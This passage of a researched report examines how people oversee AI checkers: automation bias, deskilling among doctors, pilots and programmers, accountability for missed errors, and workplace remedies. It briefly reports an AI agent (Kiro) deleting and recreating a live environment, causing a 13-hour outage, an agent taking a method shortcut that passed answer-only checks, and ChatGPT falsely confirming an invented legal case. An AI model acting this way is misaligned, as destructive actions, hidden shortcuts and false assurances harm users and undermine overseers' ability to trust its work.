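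This also complicates the results with AI. When radiologists in that test used AI, their detection rate fell from 81% to 75%, but the share of healthy women they cleared rose from 67% to 86%. Overall, they became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, with d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. The researchers had set the AI to behave like radiologists in ordinary screening, and it seems to have moved the participants back towards their usual caution about raising an alarm.

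The AI's own errors are rarer still. The German third reader missed 13 known cancers in 15,356 scans, or about one in every 1,200 scans. Each radiologist in the eye-tracking study saw several AI errors among 60 scans, which was a reason to stay suspicious. A radiologist who has read a thousand scans without noticing an AI error has much less reason to be suspicious, and may miss an even larger share of the cancers the AI misses. Total harm could then be far lower than in the experiments because AI errors are so rare, even if each one is more likely to get past the radiologist.

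Measuring this in ordinary practice would take a very large study. At the German rate, about 120,000 scans read with AI would include 100 cancers that the AI had missed. MASAI's AI group would have included only about 45 such cancers. The AI group in Eisemann and colleagues' study was large enough to include about 220, but researchers would have to find out which women developed cancer after a clear scan to learn how many of those cancers the radiologists also missed.

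## Do people lose the ability to check without AI?

A radiologist who overlooks a cancer because the AI didn't flag it may still be able to find it when reading the image without AI. Losing that ability would be more serious, because switching off the AI would not restore it.

Suppose an engineer approves a change that mishandles dates. She may know how to spot such a fault but have only glanced at the change because an AI had already approved it. She may have lost the skill since AI took over the checking. Or she may have joined the team after that and never learned it. In the first case she needs a reason to look harder, in the second she needs practice, and in the third she needs teaching.

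Testing people without AI can help show whether they have lost the ability to check. But a low score doesn't prove that they have, because people who are used to having help may make less effort without it.

### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6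 to 10.5).

The clinics were in a trial that switched AI on and off by date, so the doctors still used it on some days but did nearly half of their later examinations without it. With that much practice, such experienced doctors are unlikely to have forgotten within a few months what an adenoma looks like.

But the doctors may have searched differently. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark a spot might keep waiting when it is off. The researchers also suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused. In either case, they would find fewer adenomas without having lost any knowledge.

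Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, interpret the findings more favourably. They argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But the Polish study did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else.

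The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations that met the study's criteria rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex, alarm symptoms and whether they were over 60. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment could have missed important differences.

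On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done alone before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may already have got worse. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI.

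The fall was also concentrated among a few doctors. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. If their rate was unusually high by chance in the three months before the AI arrived, it would probably have fallen anyway. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for more rigorous trials.

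### Colonoscopy after AI in Norway

In Norway, 13 doctors performed colonoscopies before they had AI, then with it, then after it was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, analysed 5,013 examinations and found no significant change between the first phase and the last. Several differences between the two studies could explain their different results.

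| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, as estimated by the doctor |
| Use of AI during the later examinations | On other days | None |
| Detection without AI, before and after | 28.4%, 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9%, 36.3% |

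The Polish decline may have been limited to tiny adenomas, because doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination both before and after. The Norwegian measure couldn't have shown such a decline, because it left out the smallest polyps. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the Polish study could have missed a change of almost half in that rate.

The Norwegian doctors also had time to recover any skill they had lost. The experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after their examinations with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI, but doctors whose AI fails for a day would not have time to recover.

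The experienced Norwegian doctors may have paid too little attention to the AI to become dependent on it. With AI, they found polyps in 26.7% of patients, a slightly smaller share than without it. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been reluctant to use it and found its sound signal especially disturbing.

For experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is fairly precise. The odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The largest fall within that interval, from 28% to about 23%, is slightly smaller than the Polish estimate. But three of the six doctors had lower rates at the end than at the beginning.

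The result for less experienced doctors is much harder to interpret. Their overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, while two doctors with higher rates performed more than half of the group's total. If every doctor had kept their first-phase rate, this shift alone would have raised the group's rate to about 36%. The researchers' odds ratio, which adjusts for which doctor did each examination, was 1.03, indicating almost no change.

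That odds ratio doesn't appear to be adjusted for changes in the patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors' patients had a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should have made polyps easier to find. By the study's estimate, five more years of age raises the odds of finding one by about 18%. These doctors had also gained well over a year of experience. An unchanged rate could therefore hide some loss of skill, or a failure to learn as much as they would have without AI.

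### Three years of AI in Japan

A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, so its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, as the doctors in Poland did. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 matched examinations over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. Ordinary learning over the three years could have masked some loss, but the result is evidence against a large and lasting decline.

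*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, interprets the results less reassuringly. Doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. But the hospital did not assign patients at random, and it seems more likely that the two groups differed than that experienced doctors using AI missed half of the invasive cancers.

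The three studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors permanently lose their skill within months. They don't rule out that doctors who use AI regularly search less well on days without it.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and their experience suggests that some skills fade more easily than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that they were weaker at some of the mental work, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display.

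AINonline (2014) reports that pilots who relied on the computers and let their thoughts drift were more likely to have rusty cognitive skills. Pilots who keep working out where the aircraft should be may get some practice even while the computer is flying. However, the experiment tested the pilots only after years of automation, so it can't show how good they were before. Those who let their minds wander may always have been weaker at navigation.

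Manual skills can suffer too. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. They also cite a review that found cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones when people stop using them. Checking code or a prescription is almost entirely cognitive, so the pilots' good hand control is weak evidence that a team will still be able to review code well after handing that work to AI.

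Much longer reliance can leave people unable to do routine work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several of their usual tasks. This looks more like lost skill than the Polish result does, because the accountants had gone years without practice and no longer knew how to do the work.

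### Skills that people never acquire

AI may stop new engineers from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio and were told to work as fast as they could. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request.

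Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors, which the researchers consider important for supervising AI-written programs. It did not test writing code. Programmers who had used AI for the task scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. They had not finished the task significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the AI.

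Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Even experienced programmers evidently may not learn an unfamiliar library while an AI writes the code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

Scores seem to have depended on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the 26 AI users into six patterns. Average scores were between 24% and 39% in the three patterns where people left most of the thinking to the AI, and between 65% and 86% in the three where they asked for explanations, asked only conceptual questions, or had the AI write code and then worked to understand it. But there were only about four people per pattern, and they chose their own approach, so people who ask for explanations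 may simply be better at learning.

The quiz followed immediately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference lasts. Someone who delegates the first task might still learn the library through later tasks. The assistant was also a chatbot that people had to consult. Today's agents can write the whole change, leaving a programmer even less to work out, so they could have a larger effect.

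### Why a better AI lowers the value of human skill

Even an organisation that understands these risks might let its people's skills decline, because skill is expensive to maintain and less useful when a good AI is working. Gan and Gan describe this choice in a mathematical model. It adds people's squared d′ to the AI's, as in the tests they recommend. The share of errors caught is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645),

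where K is people's trained skill and G is what the AI contributes. The 0.25 is what untrained people could see for themselves, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve below it. Subtracting 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%.

In the model, training a person to check takes the same effort whichever AI they work with, but it adds less to detection when the AI is better. Without an AI, raising trained skill K from 0 to 1 lifts detection from about 13% to 30%. Alongside an AI with G = 2.25, the same training lifts it from 47% to 59%. Alongside one with G = 16, detection is 99.1% without any trained skill, and the training adds only about a quarter of a percentage point.

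Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice and training would minimise an organisation's combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. They compare three AI checkers after a long period without failures.

| AI checker | Skill kept (K) | Detection while the AI works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
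| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, an organisation with the best AI stops setting aside routine work for practice and keeps only a little training. Its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of missed errors, but still choose to accept that loss. When the AI fails, they start retraining at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

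The better AI is still worth having overall. In simulations where the AI checker was out of action 20% of the time, the organisation with the best AI missed 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest missed 15.0%. While the checkers were out of action, the organisation with the best AI did worse, missing 41.3% of errors against 23.0%. If the miss rates with and without AI stayed the same, both checkers would have to be out of action about 40% of the time before the organisation with the best AI missed more errors in total.

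These figures are illustrative because Gan and Gan chose the inputs instead of estimating them from a real organisation. In the main example, people lose 15% of their skill each period, but a period has no fixed length. Gan and Gan also assume that people use all the evidence the AI gives them, that people's own evidence is independent of the AI's, and that everyone knows when the AI has failed. The evidence on automation bias and overlapping errors gives reason to doubt the first two assumptions.

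The central result does not always hold. If an AI raises questions that only an expert can answer, a better AI could make expertise more valuable. Even within the model, skill and AI can reinforce each other when the limit on false alarms is very strict and detection is low. So the model shows how good technology could lead a well-run organisation to keep fewer skilled checkers, but not that it usually will.

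### How much skill to keep in reserve

Retraining can't help with decisions that people must make before it takes effect. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that an organisation needs one unit of skill to meet its detection target without AI. They also assume that people lose 10% of their skill each period, and that training started when the AI fails only begins to help four periods later.

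The organisation has to make four decisions before the new training helps, the first of them immediately. If it starts with exactly one unit, it meets the target for the first decision but has only 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 units for the next three. To have one unit left for the fourth decision, after three periods of loss, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372 units.

The organisation needs a smaller reserve if other people are already in training, if the failure ends sooner or if people regain skill by checking without the AI. It could also accept more false alarms for a while. In the main illustration, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raises detection by the best AI's users from 21.5% to 50.6% when the AI first fails. People would then spend more time on sound work while they are without the AI's help.

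### Minimum practice in reactors and cockpits

Nuclear power and aviation already require people to keep practising. Gan and Gan report that a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

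US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This rule ensures recent experience but barely tests the cognitive skills that had weakened in Casner and colleagues' experiment. A pilot could meet it without ever having to work out the aircraft's position unaided.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency had no good way to know how often they did. Gan and Gan argue that the amount of practice should depend on how well people need to detect errors without automation. A company that required ten hours of unaided code review a month would still need to test whether that was enough.

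### When the loss matters

A team that rarely checked cases before using AI loses less if its checking skill declines. Suppose long reliance on AI halves the share of errors people catch in the cases they check, from 60% to 30%. If the team then loses access to the AI, the negligent team from the earlier example goes back to checking 40% of cases and catches 12% of all errors instead of 24%. The diligent team goes back to checking 95% of cases and catches about 29% instead of 57%.

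Even so, rare AI failures would do limited damage. If the AI were unavailable 1% of the time and errors were equally common throughout, the diligent team would miss about 0.3 more of every 100 errors because of its lost skill. A company might reasonably accept that in exchange for a good AI checker.

However, the diligent team also needs its skill while the AI is working. If the AI catches half of all errors, halving the team's skill lowers overall detection from 79% to 64%, even if the AI is never out of action. The failures become as important only when the AI is much better. If it caught 99% of errors, the lost skill would let through about 0.3 more of every 100 errors while the AI was working, roughly the same as during the failures.

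This calculation may exaggerate the loss, because people who keep checking also keep practising on the errors the AI misses. An engineer could become worse at spotting misplaced brackets and better at noticing that a program solves the wrong problem. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation, and it would be a good exchange as long as the AI reliably found the brackets. The danger is greater for a team that has stopped checking altogether.

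An AI checker may also fail when it is most needed. Gan and Gan point out that a change to a computer system could disable the checker and introduce new errors at the same time, and that an attacker could wait for a failure. An AI can also stop working well without anyone noticing, for instance because the work has changed. People would then keep relying on it, and the usual uptime records wouldn't show the problem.

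How much skill to preserve depends above all on whether the work can wait. A software team can often hold back a release until its AI reviewer is available again, and a clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy. They may need little or no reserve of human skill for failures they notice. But pilots and reactor operators need to stay competent because their work can't wait when automation fails.

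## Who answers for an error that an AI check missed?

When an error gets past both an AI and a person, one party may get the blame, another may be legally liable, and a third may have had the best chance of preventing it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

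Uber's software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber had also chosen to disable the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. But within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges, as Elish recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which settled with the woman's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only one convicted of a crime.

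### The moral crumple zone

Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation but harms the person.

One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the aircraft's nose when they should have lowered it. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

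Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A company could treat code review the same way. If its policy is that the AI reviewer only advises and a person decides, then every missed fault is by definition that person's mistake, however many changes the company expects them to approve in a day.

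The person nearest to an error doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the lawsuits blamed the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects blame to fall on the operator more often when an accident becomes news immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to step in. An engineer who approved a faulty change seems to have had that chance, because they could have read the faulty line.

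Elish's cases show that this can happen, but not how often. She also writes about public blame, not legal liability, and accepts that the operators made real mistakes. The Uber driver was reportedly streaming a television show shortly before the crash.

### When human oversight protects a poor system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, over half of them laws or bills, that called for a person to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore make poor systems seem safe and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who have to use it.

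In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective should therefore have expected any given match to be wrong, which is a good reason to blame one who relied on a single match, and also to ask why the department's leaders had given detectives the system.

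Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad when applied to AI checking. Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. But a programmer can run code an AI has checked, and a radiologist can look at the spot an AI has marked. Green himself cites a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

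His point about responsibility still holds despite this objection, because even effective oversight can draw attention away from the people who chose the system. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, show evidence that staff can do the planned oversight, and then win public approval. A software company could apply the evidence requirement to itself. If it relies on human approvers to catch what its AI reviewer misses, it should know what share of planted faults they catch.

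### The case for one named owner

Spreading responsibility too widely carries the opposite risk. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a failure that nobody answers for it. If an author, an approver, a manager and an AI vendor all share responsibility for a change, each can blame the others.

Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, argues that an engineer who lets an AI agent cause an outage is as responsible as one who crashes a server by deleting two lines of code, where nobody would blame the text editor. The comparison works best when the engineer could have predicted what the agent would do. Orosz concedes that agents can cause damage in ways engineers don't expect, and that large companies press their staff to use them. An engineering manager told him that Meta considers how much AI each engineer uses when judging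 their performance.

Courts apply the idea of a single owner strictly to lawyers. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting document without checking the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

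The rule has not stopped people from submitting AI-invented material to courts. By late 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 such cases worldwide, though many involved people without lawyers and not all led to penalties. Still, the rule is fair, because the person who signs can look up a citation in minutes. Unlike in the Uber crash, the same person takes the blame, bears the liability and has the power to prevent the error.

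The Claude Code team has a similar principle for software, which Wang states as "You land it, you own it". This suggests that whoever merges a change answers for it. The team needs a rule like this because AI does most of its reviewing and the owner may not have read every line. The author and an on-call engineer watch the change after release and can undo it, so an owner who can't spot every fault can still limit the damage.

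The product Anthropic sells leaves more of the decision to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the product's findings "don't approve or block" a change. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* tells customers to require approval from a code owner, someone formally responsible for that part of the code. This is sensible advice, but it means that a customer's employee, not Anthropic, has approved any fault that gets through.

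In InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era*, the engineer Artie Shevchenko proposes letting code owners merge their own changes after only an AI review, as long as they notify the other owners. He warns that this saves little time unless most engineers on a team are owners, because otherwise the few owners still spend their days reviewing everyone else's AI-written changes. Since a company can't make owners of people who don't understand the code, he concludes that teams have to be small.

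### Senior sign-off at Amazon

An Amazon briefing note quoted in the Financial Times said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The note also listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of recent incidents. In March 2026 Amazon held a mandatory meeting for engineers about a series of outages, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune, citing the Financial Times. Amazon described the review of its website's availability as "part of normal business", according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a repost of the Financial Times article.

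In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business let an AI agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer service for 13 hours. Tessl's *A high blast radius* reports that Amazon blamed its staff, calling this and another incident "user error, not AI error".

The engineers could presumably have given Kiro narrower permissions, so "user error" may be accurate. But Amazon could have prevented every engineer from making the same mistake by requiring a second approval before any agent deleted a live system. When one setting would protect everyone, the company that controls it has more power to prevent the error than any user does.

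Senior sign-off makes it clear who answers for an error, but it is a real check only if the senior engineer has enough time to review the work. Suppose the engineer signs off for five junior colleagues who each submit four AI-assisted changes a day. Reviewing them properly, at 20 minutes each, would take almost seven hours. Spending three minutes on each would take one hour, but many of the signatures would be formalities. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025, so it may have had fewer people to do the extra work.

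In October 2026, Amazon revised its guideline for software developers to stress that the outcome matters most, whichever tools developers use, as Terkowitz explains in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026). By that standard, developers can't excuse a fault by saying that an AI wrote the code or passed it. Managers would also have to answer for what happens when they give a reviewer too many changes.

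### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees with AI

In medicine, an AI check can increase a person's legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports on a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one of whom had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI.

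| What participants learned about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and they learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About one-third |
| The AI found it | Nearly three-quarters |

With roughly 260 people in each group, the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, so radiologists gained little protection when the AI had made the same mistake. Missing something the AI had found hurt them much more. Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume that AI is nearly perfect, though a low error rate might also have suggested that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

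These results give radiologists a reason to agree with an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong. A lawsuit may be harder to defend if they dismissed a true warning, whereas patients rarely sue over an unnecessary test prompted by a false one. In Eisemann and colleagues' German screening study, radiologists rejected more than half of the AI's warnings. If fear of liability had led them to accept every warning, they would have found any cancers among the cases they dismissed, but they would also have had more work and probably sent more healthy women for needless tests.

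Agreeing with AI also seems to protect doctors when they choose a treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended a US experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor gave either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

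Americans rated a standard dose 5.45 on average if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended the other dose. For a non-standard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's agreement therefore raised the rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave, slightly more than the 0.3 points gained by following standard care. When 248 German physicians did the rating, the AI's agreement clearly helped only a doctor who gave the non-standard dose. German courts rely heavily on medical experts like them, so doctors may have a reason to agree with AI defensively in Germany too, not only where American juries decide.

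A change in procedure may protect radiologists without pushing them to agree with the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants in which the radiologist again missed a brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors seem to have given credit for a visible independent check, even though it had failed and the patient was harmed in both cases.

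Both experiments used short written cases, but real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. According to AJMC (2026), a health-care publication, nobody yet knows whether reading an image twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

### Dividing responsibility between builders and employers

Naming an owner doesn't ensure that the owner can do the job. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied what it takes to oversee an AI agent. They observed a computational biology team that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks and interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

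In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to stand for all of them, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the team found the shortcut only by examining the agent's method. A person who checked only the answer would have approved a method that could fail badly on the next set of flies.

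Examining the method can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The record was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. An employer who wants people to check such records has to allow time for it or give them a quicker way to find the important steps.

According to Passi and Singh, people can oversee an agent only if they know its limits, can see what it is doing, can control it and can step in before it does damage. Many products concentrate on the last condition by adding a pause button or a request for approval, but a pause button is little use to people who can't tell when to press it.

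They therefore divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should let users trace each part of a result to the steps that produced it, and should provide controls that people understand. Before adopting an agent, deployers should secure access to its logs and the right to an independent review after an incident. They should also decide who can stop an agent or withdraw its access, and give those people enough time and training.

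This advice is compatible with having one named owner, since it mostly describes what the owner needs from others. The evidence for it is limited, though. Passi and Singh's main examples come from specialists who were looking for failures, so the examples can't show how often ordinary users miss them. Passi and Singh also did not test whether their recommendations reduce errors.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep any system logs they control for at least six months. AI that reads mammograms would normally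 count as high-risk, but a tool that reviews ordinary code would not.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The two articles address part of Green's criticism by giving duties to organisations as well as individuals. But they set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and don't specify who compensates a patient when everyone misses an error.

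### Does AI shift accountability?

Even before AI, often nobody was accountable for skipped checks, although the claim that AI shifts accountability away from people assumes that somebody was. At the Australian children's hospital, few double-checks were independent, and a second signature would not have shown which ones. At the two Saudi hospitals, more than a third of overridden alerts had no recorded reason. If one of those checks would have prevented an error, it would have been hard to find out who had neglected it.

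An AI check can make such neglect visible. In the Penda Health study, the AI had produced red warnings about two patients who died. Without the AI, there might have been no record that anyone could have spotted the danger. But one clinician could not see the warnings, and the other may not have seen them. Nobody can fairly use a log to blame a clinician unless it shows what appeared on the clinician's screen and when.

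Even a complete log can mislead people who already know the outcome. In the earlier example, the AI reviewed 100 changes and 18 of its 26 warnings were false. If an engineer dismissed a true warning and a service failed, an investigator who saw only that warning would think the engineer reckless. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with a patient's images, where a lawyer could presumably find them. The jurors in Bernstein's experiment became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, so a fair record would include the false alarms too.

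A log can also help people avoid responsibility, because an engineer can point to the AI's approval and a manager can point to the engineer's. Professionals disagree about who should be responsible. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

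Most logs record what the AI and the last person to handle the work did, but rarely who raised the threshold for warnings, switched the AI reviewer to a cheaper setting or doubled the number of changes each engineer had to approve. If an organisation keeps no record of those decisions, investigators will tend to hold the engineer or clinician named in the log responsible, even when someone else had more power to prevent the error.

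## Which working arrangements keep people checking well?

Holding an engineer responsible for a change does little good if the job leaves no room to check it. Researchers have tested five remedies in experiments: having people judge before they see the AI's answer, making them accountable for accuracy, returning them to manual work now and then, training them on the AI's failures, and planting errors for them to find. Few of those experiments involved today's language models. Consultants and researchers also advise employers to cut approval requests, rotate reviewers, audit long runs of approvals, and recheck random samples, but that advice is based on argument and company practice, not trials.

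### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first may never form a view of their own. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes them think before they can accept the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three versions on people recruited online. One made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request.

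The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. The researchers simulated the AI and made it misjudge a quarter of the meals.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI suggestion with explanation | AI suggestion with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

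Forced thinking cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, and its three versions worked about equally well. But people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forced thinking also led people to reject some good suggestions. By a rough calculation, they were right on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw only a suggestion and an explanation. If that small difference is real, forced thinking would lower overall accuracy if the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. Even then, it could be worthwhile if wrong advice did enough harm.

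Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that lets engineers choose their favourite review tool may get the one that makes them least careful. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forced thinking clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to AI-generated plans for writing tasks and warns that too much friction can overload people and make their work worse.

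A code review tool could do something similar by hiding the AI's comments until reviewers submit their own. The AI's warnings in Eisemann and colleagues' screening study worked this way, but the study didn't compare this with showing the warnings first.

### Accountability for accuracy

Accountability gives people a personal reason to look for evidence. It reduced errors among the students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight experiment. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students in a simulated combat task. An aid that was right 60% of the time led to more errors than one that was right 80% of the time, but not among students who had to account for their decisions.

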